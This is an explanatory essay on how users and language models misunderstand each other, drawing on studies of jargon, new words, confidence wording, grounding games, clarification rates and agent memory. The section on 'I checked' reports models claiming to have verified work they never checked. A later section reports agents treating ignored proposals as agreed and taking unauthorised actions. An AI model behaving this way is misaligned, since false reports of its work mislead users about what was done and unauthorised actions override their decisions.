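Training a model further on a specialist field's text does not always improve its understanding of that field's vocabulary. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, a general one and one trained further on medical text. Given an extract from a patient's record, the general version chose the right definition of a medical term from five options 76.1% of the time, and the medical version 74.1%. When asked whether a word in the record was jargon, they scored 58.8% and 53.1% respectively, where guessing would score 50%.

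The two versions made opposite mistakes on the jargon question. Among the examples that only one of them got right, the general version missed 196 pieces of jargon and wrongly flagged one ordinary word, while the medical version missed one and wrongly flagged 367. The general version sometimes overlooked the clinical meanings of everyday words, such as "tears" when it refers to ruptured muscle. The medical version tended to treat a word as technical just because it appeared in a clinical setting. This is only one pair of small models, but it shows that specialist training can replace one default interpretation with another. A model trained on plant pathology might be even more likely to read the secretary's "blight" as the disease.

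Language models can fail to define almost all the words of a dialect. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tested models on the dialect of Mainz, a German city. On average, they defined 4.24% of the dialect words correctly, and the best model defined 6.27%. The same models defined 86.89% of English words correctly.

The difficulty with British and American English is usually working out which variety the user speaks. Oh and colleagues asked 17 models to identify nine national varieties of English from conversations. The best models were right about 70% of the time, and no model reached 40% on Canadian English. The models tended to mistake Canadian and Philippine English for American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British. Other models generated the conversations using rules that linguists from each country had checked, so real users'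 English might be easier or harder to identify.

*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) gives examples of such clues, including "at the weekend", "31 December 2024" and "the team are winning". The secretary's request to table the fence proposal contains none of them, although earlier messages might. Slang is even harder to interpret, because knowing the user's variety of English may not settle the meaning. The Australian expression in the title of *Far Out* (2026), a test of Australian and Indian slang, can show disbelief or mean "excellent".

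The most detailed test on words that appeared after training is *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), which collected 4,271 new Korean words and recorded when each first appeared. It tested 21 models separately on words from before and after each model's training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. The table shows the average scores.

| Models and words | Defined from the word alone | Defined with one example sentence | Picked from four options to fill a gap |
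|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, before cutoff | 34.7% | 51.7% | 91.1% |
| Commercial, after cutoff | 11.1% | 31.2% | 83.3% |
| Open-weight, before cutoff | 11.1% | 31.4% | 76.5% |
| Open-weight, after cutoff | 1.1% | 15.3% | 59.8% |

An example sentence helped a great deal, but even the commercial models still failed to define about two thirds of the words that were newer than their training. The strict scoring counted partly correct definitions as failures. Kim and colleagues found that even for words the models couldn't define, they chose the right word for a sentence 85.9% of the time (last column). A model can therefore use a new word in the right places throughout an answer without being able to explain it, and a reader could easily mistake this for understanding.

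Kim and colleagues left out old words with new meanings, such as the council's "dormant", because it is hard to tell when a new meaning came into common use. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) includes such words in a test of new Chinese vocabulary, where the best of 18 models defined 67.74% of the items correctly. A web search should help with new words that people have explained in public, but it won't show what the society means by a "double".

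### The Oxford trial of medical advice

These tests examine one word at a time. In a real conversation, people and models can misunderstand each other in several ways at once, and a trial led by the University of Oxford measured the possible consequences. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave each a medical scenario written by doctors. One of the ten scenarios described a young man who developed a severe headache after a night out with friends, and another described a new mother who constantly felt out of breath and exhausted. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what the person should do, with options ranging from treating it at home to calling an ambulance.

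The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use any other source, such as an internet search. They also gave the scenarios to the models directly. heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports these results:

| Who answered | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
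| People using a model | 34.5% at most | about 43% |
| People using other sources | 47% | about 43% |

People who used a model identified relevant conditions at least 60 percentage points less often than the models did alone, and significantly less often than a control group without a model. In choosing a course of action, they did no better than the control group and about 13 percentage points worse than the models alone.

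The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that researchers read the conversations and found communication problems in both directions. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and slight changes in how they asked a question could lead to very different answers. The models also mixed good and bad suggestions, which participants had difficulty telling apart.

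By the published percentages, roughly half of the gap or more arose after the model had named a correct condition. In conversations with participants, the models named at least one correct condition in 65% to 73% of cases, 22 to 30 points below their score alone. This part of the gap arose before the model had named a correct condition, for example because the participant had left out a symptom. Participants' own answers scored at least another 30 points lower.

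These failures shouldn't all be attributed to vocabulary. A participant can leave out a symptom without using a wrong word, and one who picks the wrong condition from a list may have understood every word. The trial didn't measure how often a misunderstood term was responsible. Participants could also borrow wording from the doctors' scenarios, whereas someone who is really ill has to find their own words, as the secretary did with "blight". But a patient can also notice things about their own body that aren't in the scenarios.

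Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that the models' score alone was somewhat misleading because people with expertise had probably written the prompts. If she is right, the 94.9% shows what a skilled questioner can get from a model, and an ordinary user was unlikely to match it. That makes the comparison less fair to the participants but supports the view that wording matters.

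The three models are no longer current, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but success on medical exams wouldn't show that they are. The models' scores on exam questions were higher than participants' results in 26 of 30 cases, and exam scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to participants' results below 20%.

### How likely "likely" is

Users can misread models too, for example when a model uses words like "possible" to express how confident it is. People disagree about what these words mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance.

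Models mostly understand words for probability as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to give a percentage for each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models put them in the same order as people and usually gave similar numbers. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. In earlier studies, some people put it near zero and others near 50%, so few people's answers are close to the human average.

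A model may use words for confidence inaccurately. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer science questions and express its confidence in words, then calculated the probability that best fitted each expression, given which answers were correct. People take "very likely" to mean about 85%, but the best fit for GPT-4o was about 36%. For "almost certain", the figures were 92% and 68%.

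The study's result of 0% for plain "likely" shouldn't be taken literally. It probably reflects a small number of answers, which is a reason to be cautious about the other figures too. GPT-4o is also an old model. Still, a model could correctly explain what "very likely" means and attach it to answers that are usually wrong, just as other models defined a concept and then misapplied it. If such a model told the secretary that the neighbour's promise was "very likely" binding, she couldn't find out how much to rely on that by looking up the phrase.

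A model sometimes has better information about its own accuracy than its words convey. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to read a model's answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

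Participants also had trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had the higher participant rating about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers, which participants couldn't see, were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors.

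A second set of explanations opened with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants adjusted their estimates of the model's accuracy accordingly. When the phrase matched the model's internal probability, their estimates came much closer to its real accuracy. The researchers found this by selecting matching cases from ratings they had already collected, so they didn't test an assistant that chose its phrases this way. Still, the result suggests people can interpret expressions of confidence reasonably well if the expressions match the model's internal probability.

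In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) prompted models to express confidence and found that an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. People in their experiments relied heavily on models' answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. They also found that the people whose preferences developers use in training were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. This could help explain why models sounded so sure, since training on those preferences would reward a confident tone. Developers may have corrected some of this since 2024.

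### What "I checked" covers

Reports of completed work can mislead in a similar way. If the society's treasurer says "I checked the rents against the register", the secretary will assume that he opened the register and compared the figures. A model can write the same sentence after opening the file and comparing every row, or after only rereading figures already in its context window. It can also write it without checking anything, because reports of finished work usually contain such a sentence. ChatGPT's assurance to Amanda Guinzburg about her essays was of this last kind.

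The wording doesn't distinguish these cases. If the model uses tools and the service logs their use, the log will at least show whether the model opened the register. Without a log, the secretary may have to wait until someone notices an error, such as a tenant who complains about a bill.

Even a truthful report leaves open what the model checked. Suppose the model compares the names of all 80 tenants with the register, but not the amounts they owe, and then reports, "I checked the rents and found no errors." The secretary assumes this includes the amounts. Programmers face the same problem with "all tests pass", which is true if the program passes every existing test, even if none of them covers the part that just changed. User and model can agree about what "check" or "test" means but differ about its domain, much as the nurse and the statistician differed about "every patient".

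A longer report might not help. A detailed account of how a model checked the rents could plausibly make the secretary more confident without giving her better grounds. Steyvers and colleagues found that explanations had this effect, though their finding concerned quiz questions.

### Shorthand that models coin

A model may also invent terms while it works. Suppose the secretary asks an agent to tidy ten years of membership records. The agent labels payments that match no plot "orphans" and people who appear in the records twice "ghosts", and uses these labels for several hours. Its final report says, "Merged 14 ghosts. Orphans left for later." Both labels were clear where the agent introduced them, but the secretary has read only the report, so she may guess that the ghosts are members who have died.

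This happens because the model and the secretary have read different text. The model's notes and search results are in its context window, so "orphans" is an established term there. Some of this text may be intermediate reasoning that the service hides from the user or shortens. To write a clear report, the model has to keep track of which terms the secretary has seen, which is the same problem the clinic's model had with the new closing time. If a task outgrows the context window, the service may replace earlier text with a summary. If the term "orphans" appears in the summary without a definition, the model may lose the definition too.

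The KoAGE tests include some evidence that models settle on names unprompted. Kim and colleagues recreated online communities where people had coined a new word. They put four copies of the same model into each community and had them interact over twelve episodes, without telling them to invent anything. Afterwards, they asked each copy separately whether a name had emerged, and counted a name if at least two copies shared it.

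A shared name emerged in an average of 68.9% of the communities for commercial models and 24.0% for open-weight ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo never produced one, while GPT-5.6 sol always did. The models favoured abbreviations, which are convenient for insiders but hard for outsiders to understand. The study deliberately used situations that called for a new word, and asking whether a name had emerged may have prompted some copies to supply one. An agent tidying records might therefore coin terms less often, although it also has repeated reasons to mention things that lack a short name.

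### Vocabularies for two

When the user does learn the shorthand, she and the model can build a private vocabulary. After a few months, the secretary may type "Do the pinks for the doubles, then a short sweep" and get what she wants, because the model has stored notes that define the pinks as rent reminders and a sweep as a count of neglected plots. Davidson would see nothing wrong with this, since she and the model interpret the words the same way on the occasion they use them.

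But other people also have to understand the society's work. If the secretary falls ill, her deputy won't be able to follow the instructions she left. Another company's model, or the same one without the stored notes, might print something on pink paper. Giving it an old prompt as an example may not be enough. In the Korean tests, models given a single example sentence still couldn't define most of the newest words, even though whole communities used them.

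People often create private vocabularies at home and at work. Workplace jargon usually has several speakers, so newcomers and people who have forgotten a term can ask a colleague what it means. In the secretary's case, the only other party is a service that may delete its notes or change its model. The problem can also go unnoticed for a long time, until somebody else needs to understand the words.

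### Models' usage and public meaning

A model's usage can also spread to people who have never spoken to it. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) argues that this could change what words mean for a whole community. If meaning depends partly on how a community uses its words, a system that supplies much of the community's text may be able to change that meaning. Externalists such as Mandelkern and Linzen ask about influence in the other direction, whether a model's words get their reference from the community.

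In the process called recursive semantic normalization, a model generates wording and people choose whether to accept it. If they do, they may reuse it, and some of those uses last long enough to influence what other people write. However much text a model generates, it has this effect only if people adopt the wording and keep using it.

Institutions therefore matter more than individuals. A model's definition of "dormant" will probably be forgotten if the secretary copies it into an email, but thousands of societies may use it for decades if a national association copies it into a standard tenancy agreement. Liapis and Panagopoulos also point out that people who draw on the same few models will tend to change their language in the same direction, whereas usages that people invent independently are more varied.

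Small changes can add up. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that each year 5% of the remaining traditional uses of a word in some field give way to the use that models prefer, and none change back. After ten years, the share that has changed is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

So 40% of uses would have changed, though the shift in any one year might be too small for anyone to notice.

A common usage isn't necessarily correct. Liapis and Panagopoulos think one sign of a new norm is that people start treating departures from it as errors. For example, "table" would have changed its meaning in Britain if committee members began telling the secretary that tabling a proposal means postponing it. She would then misunderstand the word, as Burge's patient misunderstands "arthritis", although she had used it correctly when she joined the society.

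The evidence so far concerns which words people use and doesn't show that any word has changed its meaning. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that people used language models to process at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 and, by late that year, to help write up to 24% of the text of corporate press releases. They also cite a study in which words typical of models became more frequent in unscripted speech after ChatGPT's release. They acknowledge that changes in concepts are harder to demonstrate than changes in word choice, and that researchers would have to estimate how usage would have developed without models. That is difficult because British English was picking up American usages long before language models existed.

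The process they describe is therefore plausible, but there is good evidence only for its early stages. It is also uncertain whether the result would be harmful. If everyone adopted the senses that models assume, users and models would misunderstand each other less often, but Liapis and Panagopoulos worry that communities would have fewer expressions and distinctions with which to form and criticise beliefs. For the secretary, convergence might eventually settle what "table" means, but not what "doubles" means, because nobody outside the society has any reason to use the word her way.

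## How misunderstandings are noticed and repaired

The manager of a touring orchestra uploads a list of players and types, "Book hotel rooms in Lyon for all the strings." The model books 24 rooms for the violins, violas, cellos and double basses. The manager also meant the harpist, who always travels with them. The model's reading was reasonable, because orchestras usually list the harp separately. If the model replies "All the strings are booked", the manager has no reason to object, and the harpist will arrive in Lyon without a room.

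People misunderstand each other in this way too, but they often notice within a turn or two. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people do this, and researchers have recently given models the tasks used in those studies.

### Presentation and acceptance

In 1991, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described grounding, the work people do to establish that they have understood each other. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, summarises their account. The speaker presents something, and the hearer accepts it by giving evidence of understanding, such as an "uh-huh", a relevant reply or continued attention. A hearer who is unsure asks for clarification, and a speaker who notices a misunderstanding corrects it, which is called a repair. In accommodation, the hearer skips most of this work and takes on new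 information without comment.

How much evidence people look for depends on their grounding criterion, the level of understanding they need for their current purpose. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two extremes. Air traffic controllers may need perfect accuracy, while strangers chatting in a checkout line need only be polite.

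People also try to keep their joint effort low, a principle known as least collaborative effort. Saying something provisional and letting the hearer ask often takes less effort than working out one perfect message. The orchestra manager is sensible to type "all the strings" instead of 25 names, as long as the model does its share of the checking.

Suppose the model had replied, "Booked 24 rooms: 14 violins, 4 violas, 4 cellos and 2 basses." This reply is evidence of how it understood her request, and is specific enough for her to see the mistake. She types, "You've left out Nadia, the harpist." The model books another room and answers, "Nadia is in, so that makes 25. Should 'the strings' include the harp from now on, or only for Lyon?" She replies, "From now on." The repair took her two short messages, and they now interpret "the strings" the same way, which is all Davidson thought communication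 required.

The reply "All the strings are booked" repeats her phrase, while the list shows which people the model took it to include.

### Naming strange figures

To study grounding, psychologists needed objects that people had no ready names for. In the 1960s, Robert Krauss and others had people describe unfamiliar designs to each other over the telephone. In 1986, Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs used tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes. One person, the director, described the figures in order, and the other, the matcher, had to put a second set in the same order. They then repeated the task with the same figures.

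At first, directors gave long descriptions and matchers asked questions or suggested changes. Once a pair had agreed on a name for a figure, such as "the ice skater", both could use it. Brennan and Clark later called such an agreement a conceptual pact, because the partners settle on a way of seeing the figure as well as a label for it. Pairs tended to keep an agreed name even when a more efficient one was available.

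In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), Jones, Lombardi and colleagues had pairs of students describe tangrams to each other by typing. Their descriptions fell from 20 words to 6 over five rounds, while their accuracy rose from 81% to 93%.

People who take part in such a conversation understand it better than people who only hear every word of it. In 1989, Michael Schober and Clark found that the matchers who took part were nearly perfect, while people who only listened matched about 80% of the figures in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. People who began listening to the recordings at the third round matched only 68% to 73%, since they had missed the agreements that made the short names clear. A deputy who inherits a colleague's private shorthand has much the same problem.

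*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven models that accept text and images could take the listener's role in human conversations. The conversations came from ten pairs of people who had matched pictures of baskets and dogs without error, using half as many words by the second round. Each model received the transcript and a picture of 13 numbered objects, and had to identify, in order, the ten that the director (the person giving the descriptions) had described.

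The three strongest models averaged between 46% and 77% correct, depending on the round and the objects, and the best open-weight model never exceeded 43%. Reading more rounds by the same pair did not reliably improve accuracy. In a follow-up with two of the models, telling them the correct answers after each round did not significantly change it. These models are now old, and no people took exactly the same test. But the models could reread the whole transcript, which Schober and Clark's listeners could not, so a lack of access to the words doesn't explain the models' errors.

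### People and models in the same game

Two studies from early 2026 mostly found that people and models do not converge on shared names, although Poelitz and colleagues cite both as showing that they can.

In a tangram study by Jones and colleagues, each pair worked with ten figures and took turns as director. The director sent one description, the matcher picked a figure, and both learned whether the choice was right. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or GPT-5.

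| Pair | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Words per description, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | about 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

The copies of GPT-5 reached almost perfect accuracy with long descriptions that hardly got shorter. People save effort by being brief, but a model has no comparable reason to do so unless its training or prompt provides one.

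The mixed pairs' low accuracy is harder to explain. People mostly compared the figures to things, while the copies of GPT-5 described shapes and angles or combined both approaches. In a second experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Its messages became about as short as people's, and the mixed pairs became somewhat more accurate, but they were still much less accurate than pairs of people. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures before they start. That would explain why copies of the same model did so well together. It also implies that differences in how partners conceive of things, which do little harm in most conversations, matter a lot when there is no established word for what they are describing.

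In the other study, Zeng and colleagues had 89 pairs match 12 baskets over four rounds, and let the partners chat freely. When both partners were people, accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%. When a person described the baskets to GPT-5.2, accuracy was low and did not rise. When GPT-5.2 described them to a person, accuracy began at about 85% and then fell by roughly 15 percentage points a round, partly because the model sometimes started to describe the baskets in the wrong order. Some people asked the model clarifying questions at first and then gave up.

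Some of this decline may have occurred because the model did not see the pictures from earlier rounds again. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, supplied those pictures to pairs of models, and accuracy stayed high. Pairs of GPT-5.5 given a general principle, to be "informative but concise", still used about 710 words a round, while pairs explicitly told to keep shortening their descriptions used 76% fewer. By the fifth round, the second group's names for the baskets averaged under three words, such as "bunny red eye", and their accuracy was 97.5%. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the order to be brief may not account for the whole effect.

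Short, repeated names are therefore poor evidence of common ground when one partner is a model. Poelitz and colleagues caution that repetition can arise from patterns in language without any shared plan or goal. When two people shorten a name, each relies on the other to remember what they agreed, whereas GPT-5.5 was following an instruction. Replacing the matcher halfway through the game could show whether a director is relying on shared memory or just following an instruction, because a director who was keeping track of what each partner knew would go back to a fuller description for the newcomer.

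Developers can also train models to shorten names. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) did this with examples of people shortening names naturally. The trained models improved significantly, including on tasks unlike those in their training, but still did worse than people.

### How often models ask

The matching games give both partners a reason to check that they understand each other, but in ordinary use, models have left most of the checking to users. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) made the earliest large comparison in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They took conversations in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a donation, and had GPT-3.5 write a replacement for each of that person's messages. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the person's to contain a clarifying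 question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat with conversations in which a person played the assistant. It reports that people clarified three times as often as models did, but this compares users, who clarified in 6% of their turns, with models, which clarified in 2%. People playing the assistant also clarified in 2% of their turns, as often as the models.

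However, models had much more reason to ask for clarification. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a model, compared with 3% when a person played the assistant. The human assistants had simpler tasks, which probably explains part of this difference. Models also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. A long answer that covers several interpretations of a request may include the right one without the model having to ask, but the user then has to find it.

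Misunderstandings were also more likely after an earlier one. In the ChatGPT logs, 12% of users' opening messages signalled a misunderstanding, but after one such message, the chance that the next would do so was 30%. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, though some tasks may just be hard throughout.

Shaikh and Mozannar's team selected about 1,700 real prompts to test whether models ask questions at the right moments. One reads, in full, "I need to remove a heart", which might concern a photograph, a card game or an operation. Seven models averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when no question was necessary, but only 2% when they should have asked one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may ask more. Still, the 2026 tests of research agents found a similar pattern, in which the most common response to a gap in a request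 was not to mention it.

### A puzzle with GPT-4.1

If models rarely check, users have to notice mistakes themselves, which depends on what they can see. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 40 people, who each solved puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner, the helper, could see a target pattern of four pieces, and the other, the worker, had to recreate it from a set of 24 similar pieces. In half of the pairs, the helper also received a picture of the worker's board after each move.

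People paired with GPT-4.1 solved significantly more puzzles when the model could see the board. In earlier research, two people who lost sight of each other's work made up for it by talking and checking more, but the pairs with GPT-4.1 made fewer clarifications and repairs without a shared view than with one. This may be because the model's answers gave people little reason to keep asking questions. In the logs, one participant who was unsure about a move asked "is that right?", and the model answered that it couldn't see the participant's progress and went on to the next instruction.

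The model also failed to apply corrections from one puzzle to the next. In one session, the participant told it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, and had to repeat the correction when the piece appeared in the next puzzle. Accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles, although they used the same pieces.

Some convergence occurred, mostly on the human side. GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by the identification numbers it needed to move them, and participants began to type instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". They probably wanted to make sure the model understood, even though numbers are harder for a person to remember than "the spiral". The model kept using full descriptions after the pair no longer needed them. The researchers stress that these results are specific to GPT-4.1, and other models or instructions might produce different ones.

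### Friction in 249,834 conversations

Experiments like these use artificial tasks. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations between people and Anthropic's model Claude from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with a tool that hides individual conversations, and the Stanford researchers designed the categories and interpreted the results.

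They found friction in 49.7% of the conversations. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes friction as a kind of creative tension, but the study's definition is much broader. It covers anything that slows the user's progress, including wrong answers and tasks the model couldn't do. The researchers divided the conversations with friction by its source:

| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction |
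|---|---|
| The user said too little and the model then misread the request | 42.0% |
| The model alone, mostly through limited abilities or invented facts | 38.6% |
| The user said too little | 18.8% |
| The user had hostile intentions | 0.6% |

Users saying too little therefore contributed to 60.8% of the friction, or about 30% of all conversations (0.608 × 0.497). Users are not solely to blame, because a short first message is normal under least collaborative effort, and in the most common case the model acted on a wrong reading when it could have asked. Similarly, the participants in the Oxford medical trial who left out symptoms often didn't know what information the model needed.

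Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. About half of the time they made a direct repair, such as correcting the model or supplying something missing, and 22% of the time they reworded or repeated the request. The study counts an outcome as productive if the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning. By that measure, 62% of repairs and 67% of attempts to clear up a doubt, such as asking the model a question, ended productively. Challenging the model's reasoning was productive most often (81.5%), followed by asking for a simpler answer (80.3%) and correcting a factual error (76.8%). Rewording was productive less often, and when users reworded a request after removing an image, 40% of the outcomes were unproductive.

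It makes sense that new information should help more than rewording the request. But users chose their own repairs, so rewording may do badly partly because people resort to it when they don't know what has gone wrong, while someone who can point to a factual error already knows.

A model identified the friction, labeled its source and outcome, and described how users responded. The researchers then sorted these descriptions by hand into repairs, rewordings and other types of response. They had refined the model's instructions until its output matched their judgments on ten sample conversations for each category, which is a small check for a study of this size. More importantly, the analysis could only find friction that was visible in the conversation. A conversation that ended with "All the strings are booked" and "Thanks!" would have counted as smooth. The 49.7% includes many problems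 other than misunderstandings and omits every misunderstanding that nobody noticed, so it is not a rate of misunderstanding.

### Whether an agreement survives

A repair made in one conversation may need to last for months. The orchestra manager, for example, settled that "the strings" would include the harp from then on. Suppose the model then offered to book the cheapest rooms for every future tour, and she changed the subject. In grounding theory, a relevant next turn can be evidence that someone has understood, but it wouldn't show that she had agreed to the offer.

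Chen and colleagues found that personal agents rarely distinguish proposals the user accepted from ones the user ignored (see the discussion of common ground). In their tests, 46% of the errors with the memory system LangMem arose because it never stored whether the user had agreed. With another system, A-Mem, 55% arose because the agent failed to retrieve stored information. When agents had the complete history, 71% of the errors occurred even though the evidence was available.

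Memory can make matters worse if an agent stores a proposal as though the user had agreed to it. When two complete agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, kept ignored proposals in memory, they recorded between 86% and 100% of them as confirmed information or as facts about the user. The manager's agent might then treat its own suggestion about cheap rooms as her standing instruction, and she would have no conversation in which to correct it.

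Agents also struggled with limits that users placed on agreements. If the manager had answered "Only for Lyon", the model would have to include the harpist in Lyon and ask about her before booking Geneva. With the full history, the four models handled both cases correctly in 5% to 43% of such tests.

Chen and colleagues address this with a ledger that lists each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which words in the conversation support the entry. The agent must check the ledger before taking any action with real consequences. With the full history available, the ledger raised the share of accepted-or-ignored pairs that the model got right from 6% to 56% for DeepSeek and from 13% to 49% for Qwen. With LangMem, the rate of unauthorised actions fell from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 44% to 8% for Qwen.

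The test used clear acceptances, which are not the norm. In a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, users accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and did not take up 24% at all. Agents responded to these two cases in much the same way. If a user answers a proposal of cheap rooms with "Great, what about the buses?", the agent has to ask whether that means yes, because a ledger can't resolve the ambiguity.

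### Comparing the remedies

Users can prevent some misunderstandings by defining their terms. The orchestra manager, for example, would have avoided a repair by specifying that "strings" includes the harp. This works for terms that users know are unusual, such as a gardening society's "doubles", but few people would think to define "significant" or "all". A glossary is therefore more useful after a few misunderstandings, when users know which words to include.

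Examples can convey what is hard to define, such as a tone or a format, but they often leave the boundary of a term unclear. In the Korean tests, an example sentence helped but still left most of the newest words undefined. An example near the boundary is more useful than a typical one. Telling a model that violins count as strings adds nothing, but telling it that the harp counts and the piano doesn't settles the cases most likely to raise questions.

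Supplying documents helps if they contain the missing information in a form the model can find. In Wang and colleagues' overhearing test, giving two models the conversation about one object at a time raised their first-round accuracy by 13 to 17 percentage points in three of four comparisons. Giving them all four rounds at once lowered their accuracy in the later rounds by 7 to 26 points. Current models handle long inputs much better, but Chen and colleagues' results with full histories suggest that models can still fail to use information they have been given. The manager would probably get better results by uploading the Lyon travel list than the orchestra's whole archive.

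Asking the model to restate the request before it starts takes little effort, but a model that repeats the request may still have misunderstood it. In the basket study, when one GPT-5.2 directed another, the matcher often repeated the director's whole description, as in "Placed the tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket", and still sometimes chose the wrong basket. None of these experiments measured the effect of restatement by itself. Restatement seems most likely to help when the user asks for details that would differ between interpretations of the request, such as the number of rooms or the names of everyone included.

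These remedies all depend on the user's effort. Another approach is to have the model ask questions, but simply instructing it to do so can produce too many. When Shaikh and Gligorić's team told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions, the share of its messages with a follow-up question in the emotional support conversations rose from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for people. Shaikh and Mozannar's team got better results by adding such an instruction only when a separate model predicted trouble. With this method, a small version of Llama 3.1 scored 54% on their test, while unaided models averaged 23%. The gain may be smaller in practice because a similar predictor had chosen the test prompts.

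Training can make models more or less likely to ask clarifying questions. Shaikh and Gligorić's team found that training on people's preferences between answers reduced grounding, perhaps because a rater who sees a single reply tends to prefer an answer over a question. CollabLLM, a training method from 2025, instead rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation, so a question can be rewarded if it leads to a better answer. Poelitz and colleagues cite it as evidence that people and models work together better when models do more of the grounding.

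Questions have a cost, though. In the basket study, GPT-5.2 often asked for confirmation when nobody was in doubt, and the people who worked with it reported significant frustration. A simple rule is that a model should ask when

p × M > Q

where p is the chance that its reading is wrong, M is the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and Q is the cost of the question. Suppose it takes the manager 30 seconds to answer a question and an hour to find a late room for the harpist. The model should then ask if the chance of a mistake is above 30/3,600, or about 0.8%. If a mistake would cost her only a minute, as with the tone of a short email, the threshold is 50%. This is one way to put a number on the grounding criterion. It assumes that her answer would settle the matter and that the model can estimate p, which is difficult. The predictor in Shaikh and Mozannar's study scored only 0.61 on a scale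 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A model that can't estimate p well can still reduce M by taking actions that are easy to undo and showing the user how it interpreted the request. If the rooms in Lyon are refundable, it can book them and list the 24 names. If they aren't, it should send her the list first.
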